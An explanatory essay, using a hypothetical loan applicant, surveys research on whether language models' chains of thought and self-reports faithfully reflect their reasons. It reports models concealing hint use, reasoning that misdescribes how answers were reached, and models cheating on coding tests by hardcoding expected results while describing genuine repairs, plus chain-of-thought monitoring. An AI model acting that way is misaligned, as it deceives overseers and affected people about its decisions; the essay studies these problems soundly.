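H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(A | C) is 1 bit if someone who reads only the chain thinks refusal and approval are equally likely, and zero if the chain leaves no doubt. I(P; A | C) is the number of bits by which also reading the prompt would reduce that uncertainty.

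Suppose Steve's bank asks a language model about his loan application. The model writes that his debts are too high for his income, and refuses him. Anyone who reads this chain of thought could predict the refusal, so the chain is sufficient. But if the model would have refused him whatever it had written, the chain wasn't necessary. In another case, the model might have to add up his debts in writing before it can decide, but also count his address against him without writing that down. That chain would be necessary but incomplete. Completeness by itself is easy to achieve, and even a model that refuses everybody has it, because nothing in an application affects the result.

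A chain can meet all three requirements and still hide a reason. Suppose Steve's address leads the model to describe his debts more harshly than it otherwise would, and the harsh description then leads to the refusal. The chain determines the answer, the application adds nothing once we have read the chain, and a milder chain would have got him the loan. Yet the chain never mentions his address, because the requirements only test whether the written reasons led to the answer. They don't test where those reasons came from.

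### The hint experiment

One way to find unmentioned influences is to plant one. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by adding a bias to the prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The bias changed the models' answers, but their reasoning didn't mention it. Later experiments follow the same plan:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
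3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Chen and colleagues (2025) tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned using it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used hints more, but their reasoning mentioned this in fewer than 2% of cases.

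Richard Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He put 498 questions to each model, once without a hint and once with each of six hints. Models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times in response to the five hints that were added text. They acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size predicted very little, as two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

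DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and the two studies judged acknowledgement differently. Some switches in answer may also be coincidences, since any change to a prompt can alter an answer. In those cases, the reasoning has no influence to acknowledge.

Which text the applicant sees also matters. Reasoning models usually write their chain of thought in a separate "thinking" text, then give a shorter visible answer. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined about 10,500 cases where a model gave the hinted answer. In 55.4% of them, only the thinking text contained words related to the hint. Both texts contained such words in 32.4% of cases, and neither did in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, used them in 93% of its thinking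 texts and in none of its answers. A bank that sent Steve only the visible answer would therefore often leave out an influence that appeared in the thinking text.

Those figures probably overstate how often the thinking texts acknowledge the hint. Young searched for keywords, and some of them, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", could easily appear by chance in a text of several thousand tokens. But a keyword search also misses acknowledgments phrased in other words.

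### What counts as acknowledging a hint?

Suppose a model writes, "The professor thinks it's C. Let me check that for myself", and then argues for C. Its reasoning mentions the hint, but it is unclear whether it admits relying on the hint, and automatic judges disagree about such cases. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three automatic judges to the same 10,276 cases. A search for set phrases found acknowledgement in 74.4%. The figure rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models reviewed the cases that the search had missed. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case on whether the answer depended on the hint, the figure was 69.7%.

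| Content of the hint | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer as correct | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 88.4% | 79.4% |

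Most of the disagreement comes from the cases involving the professor. In 883 of them, the search and panel found acknowledgement and Claude Sonnet 4 didn't, while the reverse happened only twice. The choice of judge also changes which model ranks highest. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the search and panel, with 98.9%, but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3%. These figures contradict Young's claim in *Lie to Me* that the rankings stayed stable.

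Nobody labelled the cases by hand, so there is no independent way to check which judge is right. The stricter one seems closer to what Steve needs. If the reasoning included his address and then a statement that it was being ignored, he would want to know whether it really was ignored, and a phrase search can't show that.

Jia and colleagues tried to measure faithfulness without relying on what the chain mentions. One of their measures estimates how much the answer would change after tiny changes to the prompt, compared with tiny changes to the chain. They tested it on two models that had switched answers after a hint. One model acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and the other in 54.3%, according to four judge models. The measure ranked the two models in the same order, as did a measure of sufficiency. A third measure, which compares the answer with and without access to the chain, ranked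 them in the wrong order. With only two models, though, even a random ranking has a 50% chance of being right.

### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

A model can also settle on its answer early and keep writing as if it hadn't. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B by trying to predict each final answer from unfinished reasoning. They trained a probe, a small model that reads the network's internal activity, to make the prediction. They also cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once. Finally, they had another language model read the text so far and judge whether it had reached an answer.

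On MMLU, whose exam questions mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, but the model reading the text couldn't predict the final answer until much later. When one question asked what "New World Order" had meant, the probe was more than 90% confident of the final answer from the first step, yet DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the three methods improved more nearly together as the reasoning went on. Boppana and colleagues found that the difference between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 and 0.227.

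Much of the extra text did little to improve the answers. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, the model kept 97% of its original performance on the exam questions with 68% less text. But apparent changes of mind were often real. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were less than half as common per step in responses where the probe's confidence was high throughout as in the others. On one programming question, the model favoured the answer that was right for Python 2, then wrote that the question was about Python 3 and changed course, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point. Across all the responses, though, there was no consistent link between the timing of a change in the text and a change in the probe's reading.

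Boppana and colleagues call the text a model writes after committing early to an answer "performative". That is fair when the model writes as though it were still undecided, but the reasons it gives may still be true. The probe shows which answer the network is heading for, but not why. If the model settled on refusing Steve because of his debts and then wrote three paragraphs about them, it gave the right reason, even though it wrote it after deciding. But a model that has already settled can write anything plausible without affecting the result.

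### Damaging the chain

Researchers can also tamper with the text to see whether it affects the answer. Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short at various points, or inserted a mistake and let the model carry on. In its reasoning on the question about televisions, they changed 24% to 20%. The model then worked out 6%, which wasn't among the options, and picked 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

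Lanham and colleagues found that how much a model relied on its written reasoning varied widely between tasks. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on algebra. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots brought no gain in accuracy, so the extra computing time alone didn't explain the benefit of reasoning. Larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

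Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, examined whether a model depends more on its written reasoning when questions are harder. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. It could ignore the error, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, followed the error more often on question sets where its original accuracy was lower. It did so in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics (86.5% accuracy), 22.3% on MMLU (74.8%) and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning problems (57.9%).

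The kind of error might have explained the gap, because the errors in the school mathematics were changed numbers, while those in the other two sets were false statements. Jia and Mu therefore also changed numbers in a harder arithmetic task, and Gemma followed 64.5% of those errors. Within MMLU, where the format and the kinds of error stayed the same, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in "global facts".

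The automatic labels exaggerated the effect on the hardest set. In a random sample that two people checked, Gemma had followed the error in 24% of the hard problems, rather than the labels' 44%. That was still higher than the 15% for MMLU and 0% for school mathematics. A second small model, from Meta, showed the same pattern. A third, trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, followed far fewer errors, and its results didn't consistently match the order of difficulty. Nobody has run this test on a model with 70 billion parameters or more.

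This is probably because a model that can find the answer by itself doesn't need the written reasoning, so a false step there does no harm, while a model near the limit of its ability has nothing else to rely on. If loan decisions work the same way, the written reasoning would matter least in clear-cut refusals, where a bank might feel safest quoting it, and most in borderline ones. But none of these experiments used loan or benefit decisions, and cases that are difficult for a model may not be difficult for a loan officer.

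Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, instead deleted single sentences from the reasoning of 16 models. Across 486 medical questions, deleting a sentence changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a deletion changed the answer 74 to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. Writing out its reasoning first raised Kimi-K2.5's score on mathematics problems from 2% to 96%, yet deleting any one sentence of that reasoning changed its answer only about 1% of the time.

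Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning decorative when it neither improves a model's accuracy nor contains steps whose removal matters. But deleting one step at a time can't distinguish reasoning the model doesn't use from reasoning that contains more support than the answer needs. In their main medical example, a man has mottled skin on his feet and a kidney injury two weeks after a heart procedure, and a blood count also points towards the diagnosis. The model gives the same diagnosis without the blood count, but a good doctor might too, because the other findings support it. Steve's case could be similar if his income and his debts were each enough for a refusal.

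### Readable steps and important steps

Even when the written reasoning as a whole affects the answer, a reader may not be able to tell which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured each step's importance. They stopped a model just before a step, had it finish 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same from just after the step. The difference between the two rates is the step's importance.

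In one solution to a geometry problem, the model twice paused to check itself, in sentences that look equally important on the page. It first wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem, which had no effect on its chance of reaching the final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That step uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

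Such turning points were fairly rare, and language models that read the reasoning had trouble finding them. More capable models did better than a baseline based on how common important steps are, but they fell well short of the best score that measurement noise allowed. After special training, one model came close to that limit on solutions that ended in a wrong answer but remained poor at judging correct ones. Du and colleagues did not test human readers. People may do better or worse, but they would have the same text, which seems to contain only part of the information needed to find the turning points.

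This matters to anyone who wants to dispute a decision. Suppose the written reasoning for refusing Steve runs to forty sentences, and he spends his appeal correcting one about his employment history. If that sentence had no effect on the refusal, correcting it won't help him. The bank could use the reruns to show him which sentences changed the odds of refusal, though this would take a lot of computation for long texts.

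However, a low score for a step doesn't show that the model could have done without it, because each of the 50 completions contains fresh reasoning. If a model always gets a sum right when it writes the sum out, its chance of success is close to 100% before it begins, and no single step can raise it much. The model might still be unable to answer without writing anything. Du and colleagues found that when they switched on one small model's thinking mode, the share of responses that were likely to succeed from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They interpret this to mean that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began its response. It could equally mean that the model had become more reliable at solving them as it wrote.

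### When the task needs the reasoning

Many of the worst results for chains of thought come from questions the models could have answered without writing anything, and Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this explains them. If the network has already computed the answer, the text can be a rationalisation, like the reasons shoppers gave for choosing among identical stockings. But if the model has to work through the problem in writing to reach the answer, someone can read that working. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also observed in 2025 that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well.

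The evidence on difficulty supports them. The text and the probe kept pace with each other on hard science questions, and models relied on the text most for the tasks they were worst at. Monitoring, in which a person or another model reads the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, also provides direct evidence. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that monitors were highly reliable at catching advanced models that cheated on programming tasks. In the experiments by Emmons and colleagues, which used tasks that the models couldn't do without reasoning, monitors detected what they were looking for perfectly or almost perfectly. Newer models may be harder to monitor, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability had decreased in its model GPT-6 Astra.

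A monitor needs only enough evidence to raise an alarm, while Steve needs the considerations that led to his refusal. A chain of thought can reveal that a model is cheating and still leave out something that affected its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) showed that this happens even when a model needs its reasoning.

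Researchers gave models difficult diagnoses to make from symptoms, laboratory values and details such as age and sex. They counted the reasoning as necessary when the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without it, which rules out cases where the model had the answer before it started writing. Among correct diagnoses that met this condition, the patient's sex had influenced at least 19%, and one clinical detail had influenced at least 24%. The models almost never cited either as an influence in their reasoning.

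An answer can depend on the written reasoning and also on factors the reasoning doesn't discuss. Bürger and colleagues point out that a model may need to write out its reasoning for one part of a task but not for another. It might have to convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing, then take the patient's age into account in a single pass through the network. A detail can also slightly influence the reasoning at many points without being discussed, as Steve's address did when it made the description of his debts harsher. The researchers expect a factor to appear in the reasoning only when the model has to work on it for many steps in a row.

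If they are right, a chain of thought will tend to show the considerations that take some working out, such as the sum of Steve's debts, and omit those the model can use immediately. The omitted considerations may be legitimate, as a patient's sex can be in a diagnosis, but they may also include things that are usually no reason to refuse a loan, such as the applicant's name or neighbourhood.

Developers can try to close the direct route from prompt to answer during training. In one method that Jia and colleagues tested, the part of the network that produces the answer has no access to the prompt while training adjusts the parameters, so training has less opportunity to strengthen the direct route. They used such methods on models that could cheat at repairing computer programs by storing the expected results of the visible tests in a table. Under ordinary training, a model might do this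 while its reasoning described a genuine repair. With the new methods, the reasoning described the cheating more openly. But a detail can still influence the answer by influencing the reasoning, even when the direct route is closed.

A bank can look for such a detail without reading the reasoning. It can use the same calculation as Bürger and colleagues and run Steve's application many times with his address and many times without it. Suppose the model refuses 60% of the applications with the address and 45% of those without it. If his other circumstances lead to refusal no more often when the address is present, they account for at most 45 of every 60 refusals with the address. The address must have influenced at least the other 15, or a quarter of those refusals. The bank could then tell Steve that his address affects the outcome for people like him, whatever the written reasoning contains.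 It still couldn't tell him whether the address influenced his own refusal.

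## Can the reasons be read from inside the network, or reported by the model itself?

To find out whether Steve's address influenced his own refusal, the bank would have to examine the calculation that produced it. Researchers have done this for some very simple outputs, including a model's answer to 36 + 59.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, did that sum, and found that it used parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a sum near 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, which gave a sum ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

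The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when the researchers traced the sum again in this conversation, they found the same parallel paths as before. They attribute the mismatch to training, which shaped the network to produce correct sums and separately taught it to imitate the explanations that people write. Shoppers who explained their choice of stockings may have done something similar.

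The schoolbook method gives a normative reason for the answer, because anyone who follows it can see that 95 is right. But it is false as an account of the model's motivating reason. The model also gave its one-word answer before explaining anything, so the written method can't have contributed to it.

### How researchers trace a path

A network is made of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Examining them one by one rarely reveals the reasons for a decision, because a single neuron is usually involved in several unrelated tasks. Researchers think this happens because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

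Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, got round this by training a second network to imitate the first. They call its units "features". (These are units inside a network, unlike the inputs that a feature attribution lists.) Many of them correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for each token. Training minimises

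Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ × (a penalty for active features)

where y(ℓ) is the output of the original neurons in layer ℓ, ŷ(ℓ) is the imitation's version of it, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The penalty keeps most features switched off, so that a person has fewer of them to interpret.

Knowing which features are active doesn't explain an output, because, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, many behaviours come from components that work together across layers. The researchers therefore map the connections for one prompt at a time:

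1. Run the prompt and record the active features.
2. Add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce the original network's numbers. With these corrections, the imitation gives exactly the original's output for this prompt.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. The contribution is a × w, where a is the activity of the earlier feature and w is the strength of the connection.
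4. Draw the result as an attribution graph, in which the features are points and the contributions are arrows. Remove the points that barely affect the output. This usually leaves about a tenth of the points and 80% of the explained behaviour.
5. Label the features by reading texts in which they are active, and group similar ones by hand.
6. Change features in the original model to test whether the graph is right.

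The graph is only a hypothesis until the last step, when researchers test it on the original model. For example, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from Dallas to Texas, and from there to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California ones, it answered Sacramento.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the addition paths in the same way. When they set the features for a number ending in 6 to the negative of their normal value, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The path for the rough size of the sum was mostly unaffected, but the last digit changed to 8, as in 9 + 9. When they did the same to the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2. So the two paths are separate, but the graph doesn't predict every result exactly.

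The researchers also found the same path in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One of its features was active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the volume's year was 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

This kind of test could help when an applicant's ethnicity and his debts are each enough for a refusal, a case that reruns can't resolve. A researcher can see whether both were active inside the network and suppress either one without changing the application. If both contributed, the bank would have to report both.

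### How much of the model the graph covers

Like LIME's straight line, the imitation is a surrogate model, but it has to match the original's internal numbers as well as its output. Ameisen and colleagues found that, for a small research model with 18 layers, the largest imitation chose the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases, after they had excluded the easiest ones. Their imitation of Claude 3.5 Haiku reproduced the internal numbers with an average error of 21.7%. In one example graph, features rather than corrections supplied 80% of the important inputs, but the researchers could trace only 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt.

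These figures don't measure how often a graph is useful. Lindsey and colleagues found that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say their published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Some of the gaps would matter to a bank. In one case, the researchers asked the model what year the Second World War ended and gave three options. The graph showed that the model answered B because a feature marked B as the correct option, but it left out how the model identified 1945 as the right year. That step depended mainly on the network's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words it draws on, and the method does not explain those patterns. If a bank asked a model to choose between "(A) approve" and "(B) refuse", the graph could likewise show that a feature marked B as correct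 but leave out why the model favoured refusal.

Graphs normally leave out inactive features too, although inactivity can be part of the reason. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for declining to answer, and a name it recognises suppresses them. Explaining why it answered a question it should have declined requires finding out why those features were inactive. Similarly, a model might refuse Steve because some sign of reliability in his file did not activate the relevant feature.

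The corrections can also hide most of what led to a decision. When a user asked, in scrambled spelling, for malicious software, the model refused, but the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source because corrections made up almost everything on the scrambled words.

Even an imitation with no errors could compute the same numbers in a different way. The researchers made the same change in the imitation and in the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction), but the differences grew considerably from layer to layer. Features can also have wrong labels. The researchers at first thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 was for any sum ending in 5, and they expect such mistakes to be worse in subjects less exact than arithmetic.

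According to Neuronpedia, a website for this kind of research, people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have replicated and extended the method. This suggests that the graphs don't depend on one team's choices. But each new graph is a proxy explanation until someone tests it in the original model, and the tests support only the arrows they cover.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

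More than one explanation may still pass the tests. Suppose an office asks for an extra check whenever exactly one of two records lists a job (logicians call this function XOR). Its program could find out whether at least one record lists a job and whether both do, and ask for the check if the first is true and the second is false. It could instead find out whether only the first record lists a job, and then whether only the second does. The two methods always give the same result, but they use different steps.

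Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR. It had two inner layers of three neurons each, so they could examine every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that links the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, there were on average 535.8 ways to assign logical steps to the neurons that fitted the neurons' activity. That makes about 45,500 explanations of the same network.

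The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places where each might be running. A place counted as a match only if changing its neurons had the same effect as making the corresponding change to an intermediate step of the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, which included both algorithms, so even a perfect score on this intervention test didn't single out one algorithm.

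The problem grew with network size. When each inner layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that started from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Every network had more than one. Training a network on several functions at once, up to four, reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem either.

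The totals overstate the difficulty for Steve. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, which would make no difference to him. A circuit that can produce the behaviour by itself also might not be what produces it when the whole network is running. The researchers studied toy networks and accept that large language models might not have the same problem, but they argue that anyone who thinks so has to show why it would disappear. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

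Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who only want to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. Steve's bank wouldn't always need one either. If his address is a step towards refusal in every explanation that passes testing, the bank can tell him so without choosing between them. If only some of them include that step, the bank doesn't know whether his address counted, and to be honest it would have to tell him that.

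An explanation of refusals in general may not fit Steve's. Most methods look for one circuit per task, which assumes that the model handles every example of the task the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found from different variants of one task can share few connections, and that a circuit from one variant can poorly match the model's behaviour on another. An attribution graph avoids this problem by covering a single prompt, but the bank would then need a new graph for every applicant.

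### Whether a correct mechanism is a reason

Suppose researchers established exactly what happened inside the network when it refused Steve. They might report that one numbered feature raised the activity of another, which raised the probability of the word "refuse". This would be true, but no more useful to Steve than the child's account of how he moved his arm. Steve would have something to dispute if they also reported that the first feature responds to debts above half of a person's income, and the second to a risk of missed payments.

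A mechanism supplies a reason when its steps correspond to considerations that count for or against the output. The addition paths meet this condition because "the sum is near 92" and "the sum ends in 5" both count in favour of 95, and a person doing the sum in a hurry might use them. The model's real reasons are easy to state, but they differ from those in its explanation. This doesn't settle whether a network can take anything to be a reason, but Steve can dispute a step in the calculation either way.

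Other mechanisms may not correspond to any reason for refusing a loan. A feature that pushed the model towards refusal might respond to a mixture of village names, old-fashioned spelling and round numbers. None of these counts against a loan, so summarizing them as "insufficient financial stability" would be inventing a reason. An accurate explanation would be that the refusal depended on something the bank can't defend, which would give Steve strong grounds for an appeal.

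Someone also has to turn the graph into words. A graph can still contain hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows after researchers remove the minor ones, and Lindsey and colleagues describe their simplified diagrams as partly subjective. A feature labelled "high debt" might also respond to the applicant's district, as the values in a concept bottleneck model can. To test this, the bank would have to vary the district while keeping the debts the same, and check whether the feature's activity changed.

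### States that a model can put into words

Asking the model would take much less work. The answer about carrying the 1 shows that this can fail, but not that it always will. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) investigated which of its internal states a model can report, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

At each layer, the network represents its current state at each token as a long list of numbers. The researchers measured how a small change to that list would alter the network's final layer, from which the model chooses its words, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

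J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the state at layer ℓ and token t, and h(final, t′) is the final layer's state at the same token or a later one. The researchers' tool, the Jacobian lens, applies J(ℓ) to a state to produce a ranked list of the words that the state tends to make the model write, now or later. The averaging separates concepts that the model could mention in many situations from ones that only affect its wording in a particular text.

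The lens picks up only a small part of what goes on in the network, but that part largely controls what the model reports. In one experiment, the model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers split the network's representation of each item into the part the lens detects, about 6 or 7% of the variation, and the rest. When they swapped the part the lens detects for that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

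The model also uses these states in silent reasoning. The researchers asked it how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped it for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Swaps like this produced the answer that matched the new word in 70% of 50 similar questions. In such cases, the model's report and its reasoning use the same states, so the report has a fair chance of being true.

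In other tasks, the network uses information that doesn't pass through these states. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages, and replaced the language detected by the lens with another. When they changed "Spanish" to "French", the model identified a Spanish passage as French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so the swap had changed the model's report of the language without changing whatever kept it writing in Spanish.

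Asking a model about a state can also make that state reportable when it wasn't before. In another test, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, so it had to keep track of their length. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the number appeared, and changing it changed the model's answer. If Steve asked a model whether it had considered his address, the question might likewise put his address into a form the model could report. The reply would then be poor evidence of what had happened when the model refused him.

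This may be why the model gave the wrong account of its addition. The lens can detect only concepts with a one-token name, and "a sum near 92" has none. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successive depths. A model may therefore be able to report the intermediate totals of a long calculation but not how it did each addition. However, number words were among the concepts that responded worst to swaps, and the researchers can't tell whether the model handles small numbers elsewhere or the lens represents them badly.

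Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the states a model can report to the brain activity a person is aware of, such as a plan to go shopping, as opposed to the activity that controls breathing. If this comparison holds, a model would report its deliberate reasoning more reliably than its habits. That should concern a bank, because a model that learned from past decisions to mark down certain neighbourhoods might do so as automatically as it writes Spanish.

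### Training a model to describe itself

Ordinary training rewards a model for explanations that sound like those people write. Several groups have tried to reward accuracy instead, which requires a way to check whether a model's description of itself is correct.

One way to test a model's self-reports is to train it to decide by rules the researchers already know. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose between options using hidden weights for each attribute, then asked them to state the weights. In a version for loans, researchers might train a model to give debt four times as much weight as an applicant's address, and see whether it reports that ratio. If the weights are arbitrary, the model can't get them right by guessing what a sensible lender would care about. The addition experiment lacked this safeguard, because anyone would have guessed the schoolbook method.

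Researchers can score such reports by the correlation between the stated and the actual weights, but a high correlation can hide the error that matters most to an applicant. Suppose a model uses these weights and gives this report:

| Factor | Actual weight | Stated weight |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 40 | 40 |
| Income | 30 | 30 |
| Savings | 20 | 20 |
| Address | 10 | 0 |
| Age of account | 0 | 10 |

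The correlation is 0.90, even though the model's report gives address no weight. A high average correlation across many such models would not help someone who was refused a loan because of where he lived.

Another approach tests a model's descriptions of its own internal workings. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite work by Li and colleagues (2025) on training models to give such descriptions. A model might describe what kinds of text activate a particular feature, or predict how its answer would change if someone replaced part of its internal activity. Researchers can check the prediction by making the replacement. The methods in the first half of this section would provide the answers to train on. Descriptions of what a feature responds to would inherit any mistakes in the researchers' labels, but predictions about replacements in the original model wouldn't depend on labels.

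A third approach needs no planted weights and no access to the network. Hase and Potts (2026) use counterfactual tests as a training signal. With a loan model, this could work as follows:

1. The model refuses Steve and states that it would have approved him with $5,000 less debt.
2. The trainers change the debt in his application and run it again.
3. If the model approves the changed application, they reward the statement. If it doesn't, they penalise it.

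Pres and colleagues treat this kind of training as one case of a general method, which rewards a model for consistency between several of its outputs. They define a function φ that is 0 when the outputs are consistent and −1 when they aren't, and train the model to maximise

L + λ × E[φ]

where L is the ordinary training objective, E[φ] is the average of φ over many sets of outputs, and λ sets how much consistency counts. L is necessary because consistency by itself is too easy. A model that refused everybody, and stated that nothing would change its mind, would have a perfect score.

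Training can make a model's descriptions and decisions consistent by changing either one. If Steve's bank wanted to explain a model it already used, it would have to keep the decisions fixed, because otherwise training might change which applicants were approved. But changing the decisions may sometimes be better. If a model's description was that address didn't matter, when in fact it did, the bank might prefer a model for which the description was true. It could also ignore the description and train the model directly to give the same decision when two applications differ only in address. Pres and colleagues describe similar training to stop models from changing their answers to suit the user's opinions, though they also cite an experiment in which consistency training made that fault worse.

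Gurnee and colleagues found that training a model's descriptions can affect its decisions, even without rewarding the decisions. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, and its behaviour then improved in the same situations without the interruption. Words such as "honest" appeared in the lens in these situations, and removing the corresponding states eliminated most of the improvement. Peters argued that people's stated reasons regulate what they do later, whereas a machine's don't. This experiment suggests that training could give a model something similar, although the model learned to state general principles, not its reasons for particular decisions.

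### Reports that nobody can check

Counterfactual training can reward a false account of how a model works. The claim about carrying the 1 would pass any counterfactual test with different numbers, as long as the model added correctly, because the schoolbook method gives the right answer to any sum. Only tests inside the network showed that the model had used another method.

For many purposes, this would do no harm. If a model's description correctly predicts how any change Steve might make would affect his application, he can rely on it to decide whether to pay off his debt. The route matters when people object to the route itself, as they would if a program refused applicants for their ethnicity before it looked at their debts. It also matters if the tests are too narrow. Suppose that in every application the trainers try, people with high incomes live in rich districts and people with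 low incomes live in poor ones. A model that relies on address but reports income will pass all the tests, and its report will be wrong for a well-paid applicant from a poor district.

Some of a model's statements about its own reasoning have no obvious test. The benefit applicant from the previous section, whose record has "no" under "reasonable effort to find work", could ask the model what it took "reasonable" to mean. Nobody planted a definition to check the answer against, and the model may never have had a single one. If training on questions with known answers taught the model to read its own states, its reply deserves some trust. But it may have learned only how to answer questions like those in its training, and would then give whatever answer sounded plausible.

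There is some evidence that a model can read its own states. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in it and asked what it detected. When they activated the lens's representation of "lightning", the model reported lightning, and it named the implanted concept in most such trials. The word wasn't in the text, so the model wasn't guessing. But the researchers chose concepts that the lens detects, which are the ones a model is most likely to be able to report. The result provides little evidence about influences that bypass those states.

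The best available check is to test the model on a kind of question left out of its training. For example, an agency could train a model with counterfactual tests, then compare its descriptions with the results of interventions inside the network. If the descriptions matched those results, the model would be more likely to have learned something general. If it did well only on counterfactual tests, the agency should trust it only about what such tests would show.

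Such a record would still come from questions whose answers can be checked. If 190 of 200 reports in the test were right, the agency couldn't conclude that the model's account of "reasonable effort" had a 95% chance of being true, because whatever makes that question uncheckable may also make it harder. The agency could instead test what the account implies. If the model replied that two applications in three months were too few, officials could give it the same file with six applications, or with a hospital letter that explained the gap. If neither changed the entry, the applicant would have good grounds to reject the account.

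## Can people learn and use a machine's reasons?

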